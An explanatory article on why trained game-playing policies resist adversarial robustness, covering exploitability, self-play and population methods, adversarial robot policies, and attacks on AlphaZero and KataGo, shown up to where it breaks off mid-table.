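# Why trained AI policies are hard to make adversarially robust

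## Policies, worst cases and the game of Go

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. But the second program plays Go badly, and one of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it. When the public played it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, it settled after some 2,300 games at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

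This result concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a trained system performs when somebody picks the situations it faces in order to make it fail. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. Here it is a trained neural network, used either alone or with a search that the network guides. The value $v(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\mu$. The policy's *average-case performance* is the mean of $v(\pi,\mu)$ over the opponents it normally meets, and its *worst-case performance* is the minimum over all possible opponents. A tournament rating estimates the mean but gives no lower bound on the minimum.

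The policy under attack is the *victim*, and the policy trained to beat it is the *adversary*. The adversary that Wang and colleagues built could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Its advantage was *gray-box access*, which means that the attacker can run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but cannot see the weights, the learned numbers inside the network. Anyone with a running copy of a Go program has about the same access. The victim also stays fixed, so it does not learn from its defeats.

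Every program loses to a sufficiently better player, so a win alone should not count as an attack. With enough computers, one could train KataGo for longer and beat the older version. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation the adversary took to train and run. They also looked for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. An *adversarial policy* wins by making one particular victim blunder, and is often weak against other opponents.

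### Exploitability

Game theory has a standard measure of the worst case. Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value, the expected result that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does:

$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\, v(\pi,\mu)$$

Perfect play, in this sense, is any policy that secures $v^*$ against all comers. The *exploitability* of some other policy is how far its worst result falls short of that:

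$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\mu} v(\pi,\mu)$$

The opponent that attains the minimum is the *best response* to $\pi$. Because the game is zero-sum, the policy's shortfall equals how much more a best response gains against $\pi$ than it would against perfect play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfall over the two seats.

Rock-paper-scissors is a small example, with a win scored as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A perfect player chooses each option a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose another player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

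| Opponent always plays | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Opponent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1/4 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1/4 |

An opponent who mixes the three options gets a weighted average of the last column, so no mix does better than playing paper every round. The exploitability is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4 of a point per round.

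This example shares two odd features with the Go result. First, the rock-lover breaks even in the long run against opponents who choose evenly, so a record against them doesn't reveal the flaw. Second, the opponent who exposes the flaw by always playing paper is a worse player by the same measure. That opponent loses every round to scissors and so has an exploitability of 1, four times the rock-lover's.

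### Why Go allows only a lower bound

For a small game, a computer can find the best response exactly by searching the game tree and working out the best reply at every position that could arise. Timbers and colleagues put the limit of feasibility at about the size of two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit version has around $10^{160}$ and Go around $10^{170}$, so exact computation is infeasible for both.

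One can train an opponent against the victim. If the victim's policy is frozen, it becomes part of the environment, and the game becomes a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can handle. The trained opponent's score is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since the true best response does at least as well.

The bound can be loose, as Timbers and colleagues found when they checked their method on games where the exact answer is available. In Leduc poker, a miniature game that researchers use for tests, their neural-network opponent recovered about 86% of the exact figure against a player who acts at random. In a larger poker game with a restricted set of bets, it fell short even against a player who always calls, winning 1.61 big blinds a game where the exact figure was 2.33. Every claim that a defence works should therefore be read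 with the knowledge that a failed attack is only weak evidence of strength, even though a successful one proves a weakness.

The same experiments show how much a policy's average and worst-case results can differ. The team trained a Leduc policy with A2C, a common reinforcement-learning method, and played it against a policy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches perfect play in poker. The A2C policy lost 0.72 a game, which is bad but does not look hopeless. But best responses to it could win a total of 4.78 across the two seats, slightly more than the 4.74 that best responses could win against a player acting at random.

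Exploitability is also a blunt measure for games like Go, where the only outcomes are a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, though it is clearly the better player. They suggest asking how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training it takes. That seems the right question for Go too. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game of that size. They did not know how hard it would be to find one or how gross the mistake would be.

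Some training methods minimise exploitability directly, and they work in poker. But Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that these methods still do not usually scale to games with very many possible moves, such as Go, while the search methods that excel at Go cannot minimise exploitability in games with hidden cards.

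### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid, starting with Black. Stones do not move afterwards. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group *captures* it and removes all its stones at once.

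A group is *alive* if the opponent can never capture it and *dead* if its owner can no longer save it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but can fill only one per turn. A stone played in the first eye has no liberties and captures nothing, because the group still has its other eye. Most rule sets forbid this move, and the rest remove the stone. If a surrounded group has only one eye, the opponent can capture it by playing on its last liberty there. This works because the captured group is removed before the invading stone's liberties are checked.

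When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, they are in a race to capture, which the side with more liberties usually wins. Human players work out who will win by counting liberties. The strongest attack on KataGo leads the program to build a large ring-shaped group and depends on it failing to detect that the group is about to be captured.

A player may also *pass*. Two passes in a row end the game, and each side then scores a point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. White receives fixed compensation for moving second, called *komi*, which is typically 7.5 points. The half point prevents a draw. In games between people, the players agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them. Computer matches are scored automatically, so a dead stone left on the board may prevent the territory around it from counting.

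Lastly, the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, because otherwise two players could capture and recapture a single stone for ever. A player who wants to retake the stone must first play somewhere else, preferably making a threat that the opponent has to answer, and good players fight long battles this way. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified form of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are short, exact and close to the Chinese rules. They are popular with Go programmers, according to the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*. KataGo had trained on these rules and their variants, so unfamiliar rules do not explain its defeats.

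### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, the program with which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reached superhuman play in three board games. At its centre is one neural network that takes in a board position and gives two main outputs. The *policy output* is a probability for each legal move, roughly a guess at what a careful search would recommend. The *value output* is an estimate of who will win. (The name is unfortunate. The policy output is one part of the program, while the policy in the general sense is the whole procedure that ends in a move.)

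With its search switched off, the program more or less just plays the move with the highest probability. Normally it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which works as follows.

1. The search starts a tree whose root is the current position.
2. It walks down from the root. At each position it picks a move by weighing three things: how well the move has done in the search so far, how probable the network thinks it is, and how rarely the search has tried it.
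3. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds the position and the network evaluates it.
4. The new value estimate enters the running average of every position on the path back to the root.
5. After a set number of such walks, the program plays one of the moves that the search tried most often, usually the top one.

Each walk is one *visit*, and a Go program's thinking time is usually measured in visits per move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how the network's two outputs limit the search. The policy output limits the breadth of the tree, since the search hardly looks at moves the network rates as improbable. The value output limits its depth, since the search can stop at an unfinished position and use the network's estimate of how the game will end. Together they greatly reduce the number of positions the search has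 to examine. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it defeated. However, the search relies on the network's outputs at every step, including in positions where those outputs are wrong.

More search visits make KataGo much stronger against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the KataGo network they attacked on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. The best human was rated 3,845. KataGo was rated about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and about 3,063 with 8 visits, within the world's top 500. Beyond 128 visits it was superhuman, and at 512 it reached about 4,500. The team estimated these ratings by chaining together results between programs, not from matches against people. This method assumes that ratings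 carry over from one opponent to the next, which is fair for normal opponents but fails completely for an adversary.

The network gets its knowledge from *self-play*, in which the program plays both sides of a game and learns from the result. In AlphaZero's version, each finished game yields an outcome $z$ (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and each position in it comes with the search's final distribution over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so as to reduce

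$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the value output and $\mathbf{p}$ the policy output. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the middle term pulls the move probabilities towards what the search preferred, and the last keeps the weights small. Search improves on the raw network, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next round of games starts from a better network.

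KataGo's creator, David Wu, greatly reduced the computation this loop required. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the program started from random play, used no human games, and passed the strength of the best comparable open program after 19 days and 4.2 million games on fewer than 30 graphics processors. It ran a full search, of 600 and later 1,000 visits, on about a quarter of the turns and learned only from those. It also added random noise to the move probabilities at the root so that the search would sometimes try moves the network rated poorly. Volunteers later continued the training on their own computers, and by the time Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, its training had used at least 15,881 GPU-days (days on one Nvidia V100 processor). Almost all of that training came from games KataGo played against itself.

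## Up to 2021: The hope placed in self-play, and the first trained opponents to defeat it

When a program trains against itself, its opponent improves at the same pace. A bad habit should lose the program games once the opponent learns to punish it, and further training should then correct the habit. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting hope that self-play should make a program robust by default. Image recognition offers some support for this hope, because training a classifier on deliberately misleading images is a fairly effective defence against them, though it takes a lot of computation. In a board game, self-play would seem to supply the attacks without extra effort, because the opponent is always trying to win.

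### What the theory promises

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching to another policy while the opponent keeps theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game, both equilibrium policies play perfectly and have an exploitability of zero. A training method that reached an equilibrium would therefore produce policies that no adversary could exploit.

Wang and colleagues cite Brown (1951) and Heinrich and colleagues (2015) for the claim that idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium. In Brown's method, called *fictitious play*, each player responds in every round with the best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the average of each player's own choices approaches equilibrium play. Heinrich and colleagues adapted the method to games with a sequence of moves, such as poker.

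Rock-paper-scissors shows how the averaging works. Suppose a player starts with rock and then always plays the best response to the mix of moves it has played so far, switching to the other move whenever two are equally good.

| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response to the record | Exploitability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Paper or scissors | 1/3 |
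| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Rock or scissors | 1/6 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Paper | 1/10 |
| 100 | 34 | 33 | 33 | Paper | 1/100 |

The player keeps overshooting, but the imbalance stays the same size while the record grows, so it matters less and less. A player who responds only to the latest choice instead cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back forever, and is exactly as exploitable after a million rounds as at the start.

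The guarantee therefore holds only if the players respond to the whole history, find the exact best response each time, and keep playing indefinitely. It also covers only the average of all their choices. The single option that the player in the table picks in round 100 still has an exploitability of 1.

Real training meets none of these conditions fully. In the plainest form of self-play, each new network trains against only the latest network, not the whole history. Limited training makes the network better against that opponent but does not find the best response. The developers then release the last network, not an average of all the networks. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Policies* that self-play with neural networks may not converge at all, or may settle in a *local* equilibrium, where small changes to either policy bring no gain but a very different policy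 would.

In Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomise. In principle, the difference between the average policy and the last one is therefore less of an obstacle than in rock-paper-scissors. But Go poses a separate problem, because it has far more possible positions than any training run can visit.

### Positions that training hardly ever reaches

Suppose, for illustration, that a Go program has a weakness that appears only after its opponent makes nine odd moves, and that in self-play the program would choose each of those moves one time in ten. The whole sequence would occur in about one game in a billion. Even if the weakness always loses the game, fixing it would raise the program's average win rate in self-play by only 0.0000001 percentage points.

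Training reduces the network's average error, so it puts almost no pressure on the network to correct such a mistake. The mistake may never even come up in training. In a run as long as KataGo's original 4.2 million games, the chance of it coming up even once would be 0.4%. With 100 million games the chance would still be below 10%, and a single example might not teach the network much.

An opponent who knows about the weakness can play the nine odd moves deliberately, however rare they are in self-play, because all nine are the opponent's own. If the opponent can reach the weak spot in 95 games out of 100, it wins at least those 95. The same flaw therefore makes the program lose one game in a billion on average and nearly every game in the worst case.

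Wang and colleagues argue that self-play tends to discover the exploits that are easy to find, and that the program then becomes immune to them. So a long training run should leave a program with few common weaknesses and an unknown number of rare ones.

This argument shows only that training doesn't teach the network to play well in positions it never sees. Neural networks often play well in such positions anyway, because they have learned from similar ones, so the argument doesn't prove that the rare weaknesses exist. Whether the network plays well there is partly luck, and someone has to search for failures to find out.

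### Opponents that form a circle

More games would help with rare positions, but self-play can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with rarity. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, asked when beating the previous version of a program amounts to progress. Let $\phi(v,w)$ measure how well policy $v$ does against policy $w$, with a positive number for a win. They call a game *transitive* if each policy has a rating $f$ that settles every match:

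$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In a transitive game, if each new policy beats its predecessor, it also beats every earlier version. Elo ratings rest on nearly the same assumption, since the higher-rated player is always the favourite.

The opposite extreme is a *cyclic* game, in which every policy's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in their class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and observe that few games are purely one or the other.

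They also give an example where self-play gets nowhere. Every policy is a point on a disc, and the result of a match is

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$$

In this game, a policy beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Each round, the learner moves a little clockwise and beats its previous policy, until it has gone all the way round the disc. Its average result against all opponents stays at zero throughout.

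A developer who watched only the matches between successive versions would have seen steady improvement. More generally, people can miss a cycle if they haven't yet found all of its members. Someone who had seen only rock and paper, for example, would conclude that paper was the better choice.

How much this matters for Go depends on how cyclic Go is among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) gave an answer that was encouraging for self-play. They picture a game's policies as filling the shape of a spinning top, where height is general strength and the width at each height is the number of cycles among policies of that strength. The top is widest somewhere in the middle and narrows to a point at perfect play, so cycles should become rarer as players improve.

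"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves only the wide middle of the spinning top, by showing that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. In the construction, players send messages with their stones. Each policy first uses half of the board to spell out an identifying number. The two players read each other's numbers and look up in a fixed table which of them should win, and the other then loses on purpose. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can arrange all the policies in one cycle where each beats the next. These policies are poor players, and nobody would play this way in earnest.

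The evidence for the narrow top is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues compared policies in nine games and found the predicted shape. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), examined more than 10,000 games between people and found that cycles were strongest at middling ratings. According to Wang and colleagues, this shape implies that cycles might hinder self-play early in training, but that the higher-ranked player should usually win matches involving a program as strong as KataGo.

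This reassurance has a gap, because human players and ordinary trained programs all try to play well in general, so samples of them contain few policies built to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which policies fall into layers, and every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. Suppose an adversary beats a champion program but loses to an amateur whom the champion beats. The three form a cycle, which can exist only within a single layer, so the champion must share a layer with the amateur. In this model, one such adversary is enough to show that the champion is nowhere near the narrow top, however high its rating.

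### Training against a population

If the trouble is that self-play forgets old opponents, one remedy is to keep them. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a general method of this kind, called *policy-space response oracles*. An "oracle" here is a procedure that returns a good response to a given opponent. The method builds a population of policies as follows.

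1. Start with one policy.
2. Play all the policies in the population against each other and put the results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in its own right, and choose a mixture of the policies in it. A common choice is the Nash equilibrium of the small game.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a best response to that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2. Stop when no response gains anything.

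Lanctot and colleagues begin with a policy that moves at random. Random play is already perfect in rock-paper-scissors, so starting with a policy that always plays rock is more instructive.

| Population | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Its gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better than break even | 0 |

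Up to the third row, the population method does the same as naive self-play. Once scissors has joined the population, naive self-play would train against scissors alone, return to rock, and keep cycling. The population method still has rock and paper in its table, so it finds the balanced mixture and stops.

The method is quite general because the mixture in step 3 can vary. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives naive self-play, and spreading it equally over all the policies gives a form of fictitious play. Balduzzi and colleagues tested several mixtures on two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources between contests. The equilibrium mixture did much better than self-play, and a variant that encourages each policy to concentrate on the opponents it already beats did better still.

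Rock-paper-scissors needs only three rounds because it has three options. In a large game, each round requires a full run of reinforcement learning, the resulting response is only approximate, and the population may need to be very large. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in their layered model, a simple population method converges if each new policy beats all current members and the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it starts in. The cycle of $2^{1000}$ Go policies lies within one layer, so no computer could hold a population large enough to start there. The guarantee is useful only to a learner that starts higher up, where the layers are small.

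Researchers were still publishing variants in 2026, including *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Later work on Go also looked for alternatives to plain self-play.

The most ambitious use of a population in these years was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) trained a *league* of policies together. The main agents played against themselves and against frozen copies of past members, with extra games against the ones that beat them. The team also trained *exploiters*. Some played only against the current main agents to find ways to beat them, while others looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Frozen copies of the exploiters then joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them too.

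An exploiter could win with a single trick that worked on the main agents, even if it was otherwise bad at StarCraft. This directly addressed the coverage problem, because the exploiter was rewarded for beating the main agents, including from positions that two main agents would never reach together. But training protected the main agents only against tricks the exploiters found, and anyone who searched harder later could still find the ones they missed.

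Czarnecki and colleagues mention AlphaStar's exploiters as a case where training produces policies that meet the goal set for them but are otherwise weak. They also mention OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, which human players found ways to exploit. So by 2020 there was good reason to think that self-play left weaknesses even in very strong game-playing programs, though how easily an outsider could train an opponent to find them was a separate question.

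### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

Gleave and colleagues tested this in a physics simulator. Their victims were neural networks that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play to control simulated robots, and had published in 2018. Each victim had practised against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. This is closer to fictitious play than training against only the latest version would be, so the victims had some of the protection that the theory recommends.

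The robots played four games. In *Kick and Defend*, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids on a round platform each try to be the last one standing, and *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots. At each moment, a robot receives the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

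For each victim, the team froze the network and trained an adversary from scratch with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It could observe what the victim did but had no access to the victim's weights or internal activity. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The team trained five adversaries per victim from different random starts and kept the best.

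In *You Shall Not Pass*, the ordinary blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of its games. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in *Kick and Defend* never stood up either, and it also won more often against the typical victim than the ordinary opponent did.

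This trick is impossible in *Sumo Humans* because a player who falls loses at once. The adversary instead learned to kneel in the middle of the platform. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack mostly failed in *Sumo Ants*.

Gleave and colleagues had predicted the poor result with the ants. They suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes, and an ant's joint positions are described by 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid. The result is consistent with this, but the comparison covers only two kinds of body, and a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

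#### Hiding the opponent

The team made a "masked" copy of the runner to test whether the adversary was confusing the runner or just obstructing it in an unusual way. The copy used the same network, but it always received a typical starting position in place of the opponent's actual position, so it could not see what the opponent did.

Masking the runner's view of its opponent hurt it against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, however, the masked runner won 99% of its games. The adversary's body on the ground was therefore no real obstacle, and the runner had fallen because of how its network reacted to seeing it. Gleave and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever did not help.

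They also tested whether any strange opponent would have the same effect. An opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in the sumo games. In *Kick and Defend* these opponents won between 30% and 50% of games, so those victims were vulnerable even to opponents that had not been trained to beat them. In the other games, strange behaviour alone rarely beat the victim, and the adversary succeeded because its training had searched for the particular strange behaviour that made that victim fail.

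Measurements inside the victim's network fit this account. The team built a statistical model of the network's normal activity from games with an ordinary opponent, then measured how unusual the activity was against other opponents. Activity was most unusual against the adversary, but almost as unusual against the random opponent. The victim almost always beat the random opponent, so unusual activity alone cannot explain its losses to the adversary.

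#### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim further against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried this in *You Shall Not Pass*. When they trained a runner only against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to deal with the ordinary blocker. They trained another runner against the adversary in some games and the ordinary blocker in others. It resisted the adversary about equally well and forgot less.

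| Opponent's win rate against | The original runner | The masked runner | The runner retrained on both opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | about 47% | 78% | 57% |
| Original adversary | about 86% | at most 1% | around 10% |

The second column of results shows why blindness is not a practical defence. The last column shows that retraining also had a drawback, since even the runner that practised against both opponents became somewhat worse against the ordinary one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on signals that are useful against an ordinary opponent but easy to manipulate.

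They then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, which had seemed almost fully protected against the first adversary. New adversaries, trained in the same way, won at least as often as the first one had before the retraining, and they also beat the original runner.

The new adversaries won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had won without touching it. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because retraining seemed to have removed the confusion and left the attacker with a more physical method. They proposed extending the defence by repeatedly adding new opponents to a pool and training against each for a long time, much as in a league. The experiment didn't show how many rounds that would take, or whether new adversaries would ever stop appearing.

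These results are strong evidence that self-play can leave a policy with weaknesses that take little compute to find and cause severe failures. They are weaker evidence of how far the problem extends. These robots moved clumsily by human standards, and they reacted to each moment without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues later noted that an adversary in such an environment can often win by causing small changes in what the victim does, since a slightly misplaced foot is enough to bring down a robot. A Go program, by contrast, places one stone at a time and can search before choosing each move.

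### A trained opponent for AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues applied the idea to Go. Their paper on measuring exploitability was first released in 2020, and its final version, from 2022, includes an attack on DeepMind's replica of AlphaZero.

Their opponent used the same design as its victim, AlphaZero, except in how it predicted the other player's moves. AlphaZero's search assumes that the other player will choose moves as AlphaZero itself would. The new opponent instead predicted the victim's replies by running the victim's own network. To save computation, it used only the network's move probabilities and did not imitate the victim's full search. AlphaZero still searched as normal, with 800 visits, when choosing its moves in these games.

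The team attacked two versions of AlphaZero whose value outputs had learned to predict results in different ways. One learned from the final outcome of each game, and the other from estimates 25 moves ahead. The version that learned from final outcomes was the weaker player, winning 23% of the games between them. But the trained opponent beat it in roughly 20% of games and beat the stronger version in roughly 40%. A developer who chose between the two on head-to-head results would have picked the version that did worse against an attacker.

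Those figures came from opponents that faced the full 800 visits from the start of training. A beginner loses almost every game at that setting, so it has little to learn from. Timbers and colleagues therefore introduced a curriculum, in which the opponent first trained against AlphaZero with a single visit and then moved up through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 visits to 800. This raised the estimate greatly, to around 90% according to the paper. Wang and colleagues, reading the published curves, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits.

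The victims were the same in both experiments, so the earlier figures of 20% and 40% had been loose lower bounds. The comparison between the two versions is also somewhat uncertain, because a better attack might have reversed it.

The drop from 90% to 65% is also an early indication that search helps a defender. At 800 visits, AlphaZero lost less often than it did without search, but it still lost most of its games. Part of the drop may have come from the attacker's shortcut of modeling AlphaZero as if it played without search.

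This victim was far stronger than the robots. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits it played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. However, the replica was private, so outsiders could not examine it or repeat the attack. The paper also gives win rates without describing the winning games, so readers cannot tell whether the opponent was an adversarial policy or simply a good Go player.

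Researchers could therefore still believe that adversarial policies worked only because their victims were too weak. The only victims whose failures they had examined closely were simulated robots that could barely keep their balance. The Go victim was perhaps no better than a strong professional, and search had already reduced its losses. Under the spinning-top picture, cycles should keep shrinking as players get stronger, so a program far above human level, with plenty of time to search, might have no weakness left that an attacker could find with a practical amount of compute.

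## 2022 to 2023: Weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. After only 513 GPU-days of training, an early version of KataGo had beaten two other leading open programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. By the time of the attack, KataGo had trained for about thirty times as long as that early version. Outsiders could also run KataGo themselves to check any result.

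KataGo's developers had already dealt with several known weaknesses of Go programs. For example, neural networks often misjudge *ladders*, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board and whose outcome can depend on a stone at the far end. KataGo uses a hand-written routine to work out ladders and passes the result to the network. Amateurs and professionals had practiced against the program since 2019, and as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses described below.

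The team had one hint that KataGo had a weakness. Michael Dennis, a member of the team, had built a board position by hand in which Black can always win by following a simple rule of joining two of its groups whenever White threatens to cut between them. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. But the position looks nothing like one from a real game, so it was still unclear whether an opponent starting from an empty board could lead KataGo into a position it would misplay.

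### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary by *victim-play* rather than self-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of the victim, KataGo, and learns only from positions where it is its turn to move. If it had also learned from KataGo's moves, it would have learned to imitate KataGo.

During its tree search, the adversary uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, as did the opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained against AlphaZero. Suppose a trap loses the game if the victim replies correctly and wins it otherwise, and the victim's network would choose a wrong reply 95% of the time. An ordinary search finds the correct reply, assumes the victim will play it, and rejects the trap. A search that predicts the reply with the victim's network gives the trap a 95% chance of success.

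The team called their version *adversarial Monte Carlo tree search*. When the walk down the tree reaches a position where the victim is to move, it draws a move at random from the victim network's probabilities. Where the adversary is to move, it picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value the search has found beneath that move, and $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's network gives it. $S$ counts the positions the search has explored from the current one, $S(c)$ counts those beneath the move, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search favours rarely tried moves. This is KataGo's usual rule, except that the averages and counts leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move.

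Sampling from the victim's network predicts the victim perfectly when it plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. The team also built a version that runs the victim's full search to predict each move. This is more accurate but usually takes far too much compute, because predicting one move by a victim that uses 4,096 visits would take thousands of network evaluations instead of one. They therefore trained both main adversaries with the sampling version, at 600 visits per move.

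The adversary's network started from random weights because gray-box access did not let the attacker copy KataGo's. The team also thought a random start would encourage the adversary to explore odd strategies instead of becoming a stronger ordinary player. The network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation for each position.

A network with random weights almost always loses to a strong network, so the adversary needed help to start learning. KataGo's training method teaches the network to predict the winner and details such as who will own each point on the board, so the network can learn something even from a lost game. The team also used a curriculum, as Timbers and colleagues had, but varied the victim's network as well as its search. KataGo's developers had published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an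 old, weak one and move to the next when its win rate passed a threshold. After the adversary reached the strongest network, the team could make the victim stronger still by giving it more search.

### The passing trick

The first adversary trained only against KataGo networks playing without search, starting with a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. After 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network playing without search.

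The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. In a typical game, it secured one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Because automatic scoring leaves dead stones on the board, the adversary got points for its corner, but KataGo got none for the large areas containing the adversary's stones.

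KataGo passed and lost in this way in 247 of 250 games that the team examined. After KataGo's final move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's own network, which had trained on such positions, estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, very close to the true figure.

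KataGo's pass was a real mistake under rules it had practised, and its network receives those rules as an input. Some observers suggested that KataGo passed because its settings made it follow human custom, but the team had switched off its optional features of this kind. The loss could still be called a technicality, since KataGo would have won by a huge margin under human scoring. The attack also stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits.

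To stop KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the team then added a rule that let it pass only when all its legal moves lay inside territory it could not lose even if it passed for the rest of the game. The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against this version. The rule hardly changed KataGo's ordinary strength. When both versions used 2,048 visits, the version with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against the version without it.

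The fix also created a new weakness. In a position called *seki*, neither side wants to move first, because whoever does loses stones. Passing is often the right choice, but the rule forbade it. In one example, KataGo without the rule passed and won by 8.5 points, while KataGo with the rule had to play into the seki and was then losing by 25.5. The team separately trained an adversary that repeatedly set up such positions. It beat KataGo with the rule but lost to KataGo without it.

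### Repeating the attack

The passing trick no longer worked, so the team trained another adversary, starting from random weights, against KataGo with the new rule. The adversary first played a very early, small KataGo network, then stronger networks up to the latest one. The team then repeatedly increased KataGo's search, roughly doubling it each time, up to 131,072 visits per move.

| | Passing adversary | Cyclic adversary |
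|---|---|---|
| Hardest victim in training | Latest network, no search | Latest network, 131,072 visits |
| Training games | about 92,000 | about 1 million |
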